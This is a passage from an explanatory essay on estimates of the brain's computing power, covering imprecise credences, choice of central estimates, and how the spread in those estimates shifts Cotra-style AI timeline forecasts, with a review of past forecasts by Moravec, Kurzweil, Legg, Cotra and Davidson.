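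Someone who accepts only bounds can avoid these choices. For example, anyone who accepts the ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s from Landauer's principle can dismiss 10⁴³ as a requirement without a view on 10¹⁵. But we have much better evidence from the brain for ceilings than for floors, so this response leaves a huge range below the ceiling. Anyone who relies on Carlsmith's figure of 10²¹ is already using probabilities rather than a bound of this kind, because he gave a probability of less than 10% that more is required.

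An imprecise credence is a state of confidence represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have complete and precise opinions, and who together represent one person's beliefs. When new evidence arrives, members who had given it no chance drop out, and the others update in the ordinary way.

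The range in the table comes from a committee of three, each of whom has a bell curve over exponents with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Their medians are 10¹⁴ (Moravec's 1998 figure), 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure) and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons). They give probabilities of 69%, 50% and 7%, respectively, that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. The range "7% to 69%" leaves out some of what the committee thinks, such as the members' agreement that 10²⁵ FLOP/s is almost certainly enough.

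The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, wrote that an imprecise credence may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify any particular number. It needn't come from laziness or a failure to examine one's own opinions.

Some of the main defenders of imprecise credences represent a complete lack of evidence as the whole interval from 0% to 100%, which seems to express full suspension of judgement. Del Rio points out a problem with this that also arises for brain estimates. A person with no view about the requirement should still be more confident that 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough than that 10¹⁵ is, because the larger amount is enough whenever the smaller one is. Yet both claims get the same interval. The usual rule counts a person as more confident in one claim than another only if every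 committee member gives the first a higher probability. A member who gives 0% to the larger amount being enough must also give 0% to the smaller one, so the rule doesn't count the person as more confident in the larger amount.

Del Rio considers two repairs. The first excludes probabilities of exactly 0% and 100%. The second loosens the rule to require only that some members give the claim a higher probability and none give it a lower one. With either repair, someone can fully suspend judgement without treating all claims about brain compute alike.

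Imprecise credence describes a person's state of mind, while deep uncertainty describes the situation they are in. The term's standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, one or more of the following:

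- which models describe how the main forces shaping the future are related
- which probability distributions to use for the key quantities in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

By this definition, the number of synapses in the brain isn't deeply uncertain, because scientists know what they are counting and roughly how large their error could be. The level of detail a simulation needs is a much better example, because experts disagree about the model itself and have no agreed way to put probabilities on the alternatives. The third condition can affect how people use the estimate, but not the estimate itself.

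Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy carefully optimised for a "best guess" forecast may fail when something unexpected happens. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on 10¹⁵, but a weaker reason to reject a central estimate, since a person can use one without optimising every plan for it.

### Using a figure without believing it

A person can to some extent combine full suspension of judgement with a single working number, because using a figure doesn't require believing it. The philosopher L. J. Cohen called this kind of use acceptance. In 1992 he defined accepting a claim p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p" (quoted in *Mind and Supermind*). Someone who accepts a claim treats it as a premise when working out what to do or think in a particular context.

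Cohen thought that people can choose what to accept but not what to believe, and that belief comes in degrees whereas acceptance is all or nothing. So someone who is only 50% confident that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough can still fully accept that figure while doing a calculation.

Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, collects several examples of accepting a claim without believing it. A lawyer may accept, for professional purposes, that a client is innocent. People use Newton's laws to calculate where a projectile will land, although they know that relativity has replaced those laws. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone planning a building project gets a range of prices from contractors and accepts that each job will cost the top of its range.

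Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. He distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and from pretence. Someone can suppose that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough just to work out the consequences, but accepting it means being prepared to make plans and spend money on that basis.

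Someone who doubts every published figure can still accept one as a provisional estimate for a particular purpose. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, uses 10¹⁶ as a unit. Other people may copy the number and forget why it was accepted. Stating the purpose and the spread of published estimates alongside the figure makes this less likely.

People can also accept a probability. Building on a proposal by the philosopher Sarah Moss, Lennertz suggests that someone with an imprecise credence, such as a 10–80% credence that it will rain tomorrow, accepts for the decision at hand that the probability is a particular number in that range. A funder whose credence in the 10¹⁵ claim runs from 7% to 69% could therefore accept 50% while planning one year's grants and keep the wider range afterwards. Moss and Lennertz allow the accepted number to change between occasions without new evidence.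 Critics of imprecise credences think this freedom can lead to foolish combinations of bets.

It may also be possible to believe a claim without accepting it. *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (2026) rejects the common assumption that someone who suspends judgement about a claim cannot also believe it. On this view, a funder could believe that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough and still suspend judgement by declining to use that claim as a premise when deciding on grants.

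### Which number is central?

Bratman's planner accepts the top of each price range out of caution. Someone who wants a middle number instead must still decide what "middle" means, and for brain estimates that choice makes a large difference.

Take eight figures from the estimates described earlier:

- 10¹⁴, Moravec's 1998 estimate
- 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central figure
- 10¹⁶, the low end of AI Impacts' estimate from communication
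- 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range
- 10¹⁸, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons
- 10²¹, the amount that Carlsmith thought had less than a 10% chance of being too little
- 10²⁵, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for chemical concentrations within cells
- 10⁴³, their figure for individual molecules

The median has half the figures on each side. With eight figures, it falls between the middle two, here halfway between the exponents 17 and 18. Another option is to average the exponents, which gives the geometric mean. The ordinary arithmetic mean is the sum of the figures themselves divided by eight.

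| Method | All eight figures | Without 10⁴³ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10¹⁷·⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Average of the exponents | About 10²¹·¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Arithmetic mean | About 10⁴² | About 10²⁴ |

The arithmetic mean is the largest figure, 10⁴³, divided by the number of figures, because the others are too small to affect it. Averaging the exponents gives the smaller figures some influence, but removing 10⁴³ still lowers the result by a factor of more than 1,000. Removing it lowers the median by a factor of only about three.

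The same thing happens with a probability distribution. Suppose someone's credences form a bell curve over exponents, with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a standard deviation of *s* orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean is then:

mean = 10¹⁵ × 10^(1.15 × *s*²)

If *s* is 2, the exponent rises by about 4.6 and the mean is about 4 × 10¹⁹, or 40,000 times the median. About 99% of the probability lies below the mean, so it is a poor central estimate.

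The mean is also very sensitive to the spread, which Carlsmith's published probabilities for 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ don't determine. With the median fixed at 10¹⁵, they allow a bell curve with a standard deviation of up to about 4.7 orders of magnitude. At that limit, the arithmetic mean would be about 10⁴⁰. Carlsmith's probabilities aren't precise enough to choose between a mean of 4 × 10¹⁹ and a mean of 10⁴⁰, but the median is the same in both cases.

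The median is especially suitable for forecasting dates because the date depends on the exponent of the requirement. If the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every year, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by about 3.3 years, whether the increase is from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Using the mean of 4 × 10¹⁹ instead of the median of 10¹⁵ would delay the forecast date by about 15 years, and by then there would be a 99% chance that enough computing power was already available.

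As long as available computing power keeps rising, the median requirement gives the median date when sufficient hardware will be available, even if growth speeds up or slows down. The average exponent gives the average date only if growth is steady, and a few extreme estimates can change that average greatly.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice for some other purposes. If a company had promised to buy however much computing power turned out to be necessary, at a fixed price per FLOP/s, its expected bill would depend on the mean. Estimating how many AI individuals a stock of chips could support, as Shiller does, would take yet another number, because that calculation divides by the requirement and low values therefore have the most influence. For the bell curve with a standard deviation of two, the expected number of individuals is the same as if each one needed only about 2.5 × 10¹⁰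 FLOP/s. So a central estimate suited to one calculation can be badly wrong for another, even when the credences are the same.

### What pooling can and can't do

Pooling combines several people's estimates or probabilities into one. The simplest method, linear pooling, averages their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this hides disagreement. If one expert gives the 10¹⁵ claim a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given it 50%.

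Averaging experts' probabilities can also create a connection that none of them believed in. Suppose two experts agree that the number of synapses has nothing to do with whether dendrites need detailed modelling. One gives a probability of 1/3 to a high synapse count and 1/3 to dendrites needing detailed modelling, and the other gives 2/3 to each. The first expert's probability that both claims are true is 1/9 and the second's is 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. But the averaged probability of each claim alone is 1/2, so if the claims were unrelated, the chance of both would be 25%. In the pooled opinion, a high synapse count is therefore evidence that dendrites need detailed modelling, although both experts deny this. The result is partly defensible, because learning that the synapse count is high is some reason to trust the second expert more about dendrites too.

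These problems arise even among estimates that answer the same question, and the eight figures above don't all answer the same one. Moravec's figure for efficient programs and Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking every molecule could both be correct, so averaging them wouldn't settle any disagreement. Carlsmith thought the requirement was probably much lower than 10²¹, so that figure isn't his best guess.

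The V100 chip illustrates the problem with a central estimate, because its true capacity is known to be 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Averaging the exponents of these two figures gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is more than 400 times what the chip can do and far too little to simulate its transistors.

Extreme values have little effect on the median, but it can't fix this either, because it depends on which figures someone includes. Sandberg and Bostrom's five figures described earlier have a median of 10²² on their own because their report gives a separate estimate for each level of detail. Adding all nine estimates that count spikes through synapses would bring the median of a combined list back down, even though those estimates share the same basic assumption.

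A better method is to choose one question and treat the figures for different levels of detail as conditional answers to it. For the question of how many FLOP/s are enough to match human performance, 10⁴³ is the answer if a simulation has to track every molecule. Giving that possibility a 1% chance has little effect on the median estimate, but it makes the arithmetic mean at least 10⁴¹.

This method still requires a probability for each level of detail, and experts can't agree on those probabilities. Carlsmith avoided part of the problem by giving his more specific probabilities for only one type of brain model. He would have had to answer further questions to give them for the minimum FLOP/s that could match human performance.

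## How much does the spread move the forecast date?

If a forecast is based on the brain's computing power, an error in the FLOP/s estimate leads to an error in the forecast date. How many years the date moves depends on how steeply the required training compute rises with the brain estimate, and on how fast the compute that developers can afford is growing. Cotra (2020) gives numbers for both in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*.

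TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defines as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. For a model trained in 2020, she took this to mean speeding up economic growth about tenfold. She forecasts when training such a model becomes affordable, so the system itself may arrive some years later.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She raises it to 10¹⁶ for the AI system because she expects today's designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. This is the compute for one "subjective second", the time in which the system takes in as much as a person would in a second. For a language model, that is about three or four words.

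The next step is to estimate the model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Existing neural networks perform roughly 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra thought that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would match the speed at which people talk, type and react. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is within the usual range for the number of synapses in a human brain.

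Cotra used theory and experiments with existing models to estimate that the number of training examples a model needs rises with its number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about 6.3 times as many examples.

The cost of each example depends on what Cotra calls the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time has to pass before anyone can tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, it is about a second. For a model that learns from feedback on whole novels, it could be years. Putting these together:

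training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in seconds, P is the number of parameters and K is a constant. In one of Cotra's examples, K is about 1,700 and the model can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10¹¹ FLOP/s, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020, and Cotra wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on a model that plays games.

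The formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP with the central values for a human-sized model and a horizon of 32 seconds. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for short horizons is lower, about 10³¹ FLOP.

The brain figure enters this formula twice, because a larger F also means a larger P. If the figure rises tenfold, each second of training uses ten times as much compute and training takes 6.3 times as many examples. Training compute therefore rises 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to 2.

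### The six anchors

Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, or whether the formula was the best guide, so she gave weights to six hypotheses about how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10-fold |
| Short horizon | Formula, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 63-fold |
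| Genome | Formula, but with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10-fold |
| Medium horizon | Formula, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 63-fold |
| Long horizon | Formula, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 63-fold |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | Up to 10-fold |
| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | Not stated | 10% | None |

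The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Even after that adjustment, the anchor implied a good chance that some company could already have trained transformative AI quite cheaply. Since none had, Cotra ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

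The case for a long horizon is that a transformative system would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution selected for over many generations. If training has to select for it in the same way, a single training example could last months or years. But developers might avoid this by rewarding behaviour that experts expect to work out well, by having the model imitate people, or by breaking long reasoning into short steps. Cotra thought some mixture of these would probably shorten the horizon to hours or days, so she gave the medium anchor the most weight.

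The genome anchor uses a long horizon but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Since the genome fixes the number of parameters, the brain figure enters the formula only once.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as intelligent as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ animals alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. This calculation doesn't use the estimate for the human brain, but a reason for changing that estimate may also apply to the worm's. Counting ten times as many FLOP for each spike would raise both estimates, while finding more synapses in the human cortex would raise only the human one.

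An extra order of magnitude in the brain figure adds about 1.5 orders of magnitude to training compute, on a weighted average of the six anchors. The increase that matters for the median date is probably closer to 1.8 orders of magnitude, because the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor. The anchors with lower medians have 35% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%.

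Cotra treated the last 10% as worlds in which nobody develops transformative AI this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible.

### From training compute to a date

To find when anyone could afford these amounts, Cotra extended trends in prices, algorithms and spending. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, explains in a 2022 guide to the model, she assumed that:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, and levels off after falling a millionfold
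- better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy

Cotra set the starting point for spending at $1 billion in 2025. The result was about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

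### Years per order of magnitude

Effective compute combines all three trends. If it grows *g*-fold each year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is:

years per order of magnitude = 1 ÷ log₁₀(*g*)

Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Cotra's model assumed 3.6-fold annual growth and that actual growth was 10.7-fold. The 3.6 seems high for her long-run assumptions. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year, prices that halve every 2.5 years add a factor of 1.32, and algorithms add about 1.29, for a total of only 2.4-fold a year. The 3.6 may include the rapid rise in spending that she expected before 2025.

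The table shows how far apart two forecasts would be if one used 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain and the other used 10¹⁷, the ends of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Gap if training compute rises in proportion | Gap if it rises by 1.8 orders for each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 2.6 | 10.5 years | 19 years |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 7.2 years | 13 years |
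| 10.7-fold | 0.97 | 3.9 years | 7 years |

The proportional column applies to the lifetime and genome anchors, and to simpler forecasts like Moravec's. The last column applies to the three horizon anchors, which have 65% of the weight. The gaps in that column aren't very sensitive to the exponent of 0.8. If the number of training examples had to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, the gap at 3.6-fold growth would be 14 years instead of 13.

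So a 10,000-fold disagreement about the computing power needed to match the brain moves the forecast date by between four and nineteen years. That is a lot for someone deciding what to do this decade, but much less than one might expect from a factor of 10,000.

### When growth slows down

The conversion assumes constant growth, and Cotra's model doesn't have it. Her spending trend approaches its ceiling around 2040, after which spending grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Prices level off some 50 years after the start of the forecast. Using her rates, with algorithms improving 1.29-fold a year, an order of magnitude becomes steadily more expensive:

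| What is still improving | Annual growth | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, prices and algorithms | 2.4-fold | 2.6 |
| Prices and algorithms, with spending at its ceiling | 1.75-fold | 4.1 |
| Algorithms only | 1.33-fold | 8.2 |
| Only the size of the economy | 1.03-fold | 78 |

The same spread in brain estimates therefore moves the forecast date by more years if the crossing comes late. Suppose the medium-horizon anchor on its own gives 2052 when the brain figure is 10¹⁵, and spending reaches its ceiling in 2040. A brain figure of 10¹³ would give about 2038 and 10¹⁷ about 2067, a gap of 29 years, which is more than twice what constant 3.6-fold growth implies. Carlsmith's high-end figure of 10²¹ would push the date well past 2100, whereas under constant 3.6-fold growth the same change would move it by only 19 years.

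Low requirements face a different limit because the forecast date can't be in the past. With a brain figure of 10¹³, the short-horizon median falls from 10³¹ to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the amounts to which Cotra had already assigned less probability because no company had succeeded with them. Within her framework, the absence of transformative AI is therefore some evidence against combining a low brain figure with a short horizon. It is much weaker evidence against combining a low brain figure with a long horizon.

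### Which inputs matter most

An error in the growth rate adds up over the whole distance between today's training runs and the requirement, which Alexander describes as about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing that distance takes 22 years if training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold, a difference of ten years. At 3.6-fold growth, the estimate of the brain's computing power would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 to move the date that much.

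Several people have rerun the model with other inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute, used predictions from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. About 30 "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records, had answered questions that roughly matched Cotra's inputs for prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar replaced those inputs with their median answers and left the training requirements alone, so the brain figure stayed the same.

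Replacing Cotra's inputs with the tournament's moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. The most aggressive of the tournament's inputs gave about 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100. Spending mattered most. The superforecasters' answers implied that it would double every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 in the version of Cotra's inputs that Hadshar used. Over 25 years, spending would grow eightfold at the slower rate and a thousandfold at the faster one. The superforecasters also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, a small fraction of Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. The second most important input was the price of computing, which they expected to halve every 4.1 years instead of 2.5. They expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but not by enough to offset the other differences.

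These comparisons are rough because the tournament asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for large companies' discounts, and because the tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition. The forecasters also weren't endorsing the model. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was under 4%.

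Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, estimated that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's FLOP/s, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. He also assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that hardware would progress slightly more slowly, and he gave less weight to the genome and evolution anchors. Together, these changes brought the median forward from 2052 to 2036. A more aggressive version gave 2032, and one that allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions gave 2041.

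Hobbhahn's table reports only the combined effect, but we can use the conversion to estimate roughly how much the brain-related change contributed. Going from ten times the brain's FLOP/s to a third of it is a drop of 1.5 orders of magnitude, which converts to 2.7 orders of magnitude in training compute. At 2.4-fold annual growth, that moves the forecast date by about seven years, a little under half of the total shift.

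Changing only the growth rates can move the date nearly as much as all of Hobbhahn's changes. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median forecast of 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, when John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth figures, the date moved to 2030.

By contrast, the choice of anchors matters little. Alexander finds that the model's estimates "barely change" if one keeps only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and the median was already in the middle one. Much of the criticism has focused on the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list proposals that would raise it from 10⁴¹ to as much as 10⁶⁰ FLOP, the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth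 molecule by molecule. Raising it would lower the chance of transformative AI by 2100 but hardly affect the median date, because 10⁴¹ FLOP is already far more than anyone could afford in 2052.

The brain figure still matters in Alexander's test, because the anchor he keeps is one of the three in which it enters twice. The horizon matters too, and the test doesn't show otherwise. Cotra's medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Being sure of one rather than the other would move the date by 13 years at 3.6-fold growth, or 7 years at 10.7-fold, which is almost the same as the effect of moving the brain figure from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

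A reasonable ranking of the inputs by how much they move the forecast date puts growth in effective compute first, with spending and algorithms as its most important parts. The brain figure and the horizon come next, about equal, and the weights on the remaining anchors come last. This order depends on how wrong each input could plausibly be. Hadshar warns that the model is very sensitive to the training requirements, and that if these are low enough, even the tournament's slow growth is consistent with very short timelines. For someone who takes 10²¹ FLOP/s seriously as an estimate for the brain, the brain figure probably belongs first.

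Cotra divided her own research time in nearly the opposite order, spending most of it on the training requirements and the least on algorithms. Hadshar records that she considered her hardware forecasts the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she hadn't interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's forecasts.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out that the model uses a distribution for the training requirement, running from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but single guesses for prices, algorithms and spending. The spread in the forecast date therefore reflects uncertainty about the brain but not about growth. The post argues that including both would make the forecast wider and later, since prices had recently been halving only every three to four years. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty should also make very early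 dates more likely. Cotra did publish conservative and aggressive versions, which gave a 2% and 45% chance of transformative AI by 2036, compared with 18% in her best guess (*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*).

Treating growth as uncertain would also make the value of a better brain estimate uncertain, because the growth rate determines how many years each order of magnitude moves the forecast. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts software progress at about fourfold a year, with substantial uncertainty. Combined with the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute that Alexander takes from Epoch AI, this makes effective compute grow about 14-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s moves the forecast by about six years.

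## How have forecasts built on brain estimates fared?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and we can now check some of their predictions. Most of them were predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The table lists the dates for hardware and AI separately because the two kinds of forecast have very different track records.

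| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Date for hardware | Date for AI | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2010 for $10 million, 2030 for $1,000 | 2010 or about 2028, depending on the reading | Hardware came early |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s for $1,000 | 2040 to 2050 | Hardware roughly on course |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Not covered here | 2029 | Not yet due |
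| Legg, from 2001 | None stated | None tied to the brain | About 2028 | Not yet due |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | Same as the AI date | 2052, revised to 2040 in 2022 | Looks too late |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's method | Same as the AI date | About 2043 | Looks too late |

### Moravec's hardware came early

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second, by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In 1974 he suggested connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could do this in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. He was almost as hopeful in his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where he estimated that computers were a factor of a million short of the brain and argued that engineers could close the gap in ten years.

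Moravec recalled in 2004 that AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990. As chips got cheaper, the price of a computer of that speed fell from a million dollars in the 1970s to tens of thousands by the mid-1980s, and laboratories bought these cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

In a 2012 review of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala use the category "plans" for claims that a project will succeed if someone decides to carry it out. Moravec's 1974 proposal fits that description. Nobody funded it, so we can't tell from its failure whether 10¹² was too low.

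By 1988 Moravec had raised his brain figure to 10¹³, which he described in *The Universal Robot* as the power of ten thousand Cray supercomputers. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, if prices kept falling at the same rate. Several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech passed it for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) reported about 10¹³ FLOP/s at the end of 2009 from a PC with two high-end graphics cards. That PC probably cost more than $1,000, and graphics cards reach such speeds only on certain kinds of arithmetic, but it existed 20 years before Moravec's date of 2030.

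His 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s also looks about right. In 2020, a V100 chip provided that much for about $10,000. If prices halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the same computing power will cost $1,000 by about 2028.

It is less clear when Moravec expected the AI itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that in 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010. But in *Mind Children*, 2010 is the date for the supercomputer. The book also mentions human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028, and readers disagree about whether that means intelligent machines or only affordable hardware.

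If Moravec's date of 2010 was a forecast of AI, it was wrong. Hardware that was powerful enough by his figure had existed since the early 2000s, but AI researchers weren't using it. He noted in 2004 that the big machines weren't available for robotics. The company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles that ran on about 10⁹ operations per second, roughly the brainpower of a guppy by his numbers.

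By the late 1990s, Moravec was forecasting a long gap between the arrival of the hardware and that of human-level robots. His 1998 paper predicted hardware with the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

His hardware dates changed mainly because he assumed a smaller budget. Between 1974 and 1998 his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which takes about seven doublings of computing power per dollar to make up. Over the same period his assumed budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which takes more than 21 doublings. About three-quarters of the extra wait therefore came from his no longer expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine. AI companies now do spend billions on data centres, but decades later than he first assumed.

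### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029, and according to the AI Futures Project he has kept to that date ever since. Like Moravec, he extended the trend in computing power until it passed his estimates for the brain.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 may turn out to be very accurate, but that would be weak evidence for the calculation behind it. His brain figures estimate the computation needed to run a system. Training one takes vastly more, so the quantity he estimated wasn't the main constraint.

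Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has predicted since the early 2000s that human-level AI will arrive around 2028. The AI Futures Project says that he, like Moravec and Kurzweil, based his forecast on the number of operations the brain performs per second, but his own explanations of the forecast don't support this.

In his 2009 post, Legg gave no figure for the brain's computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputers to pass 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030, and he conveyed the size of that number by comparing it with the number of neurons in all human brains combined. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. He used neuroscience for clues about design. For example, the brain appears to learn from rewards using a method that computer scientists had also developed, which he took as a sign that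 the method belonged in an AGI.

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he arrived at the date. He had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001 and accepted its claim that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He expected researchers to find algorithms that improve with scale, because this growth would make them increasingly valuable. He also worked out that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and guessed that this would eventually lead to AGI.

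Legg's human benchmark was the amount of experience in a lifetime, so someone who doubted every published estimate of brain compute could have made the same forecast. Any influence from those estimates came indirectly, through Kurzweil's book.

Legg's stated uncertainty also grew much wider between 2009 and 2011, while his central estimate stayed about the same. In 2009 his most likely year for AGI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields gave similar estimates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample. In a 2011 interview he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018,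 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

### Cotra and Davidson

Alexander credits Cotra's 2020 forecast with correctly predicting that AI would improve mainly through larger amounts of computation, and with roughly predicting the growth in spending on data centres. But he thinks its date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and that serious discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra moved her date to 2040 in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She attributed most of that change to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

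Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's approach to the training requirement and added a feedback loop. The model divides AI research and chip design into many tasks. As AI systems become able to do more of these tasks, research speeds up and produces better AI systems. Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do all tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In the model, spending surges when investors realise what AI could be worth, a "wake-up" that Davidson guessed would come in about 2034.

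Alexander gives the model's median as 2043, while the central settings in its interactive version give about 2040. Both dates will prove late if current expectations are right, but nobody can yet call these forecasts wrong. They look wrong because the inputs have grown faster than both authors assumed.

### Two versions of the growth error

Alexander's retrospective and John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, on which Alexander drew, give different numbers for this error. Both use measured growth rates from Epoch AI.

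| Annual growth | Alexander | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, as the old models assumed | 3.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Physical training compute, as measured | 3.6-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms, as measured | 3.0-fold | About 3-fold |
| Effective compute, as measured | 10.7-fold | About 12-fold |

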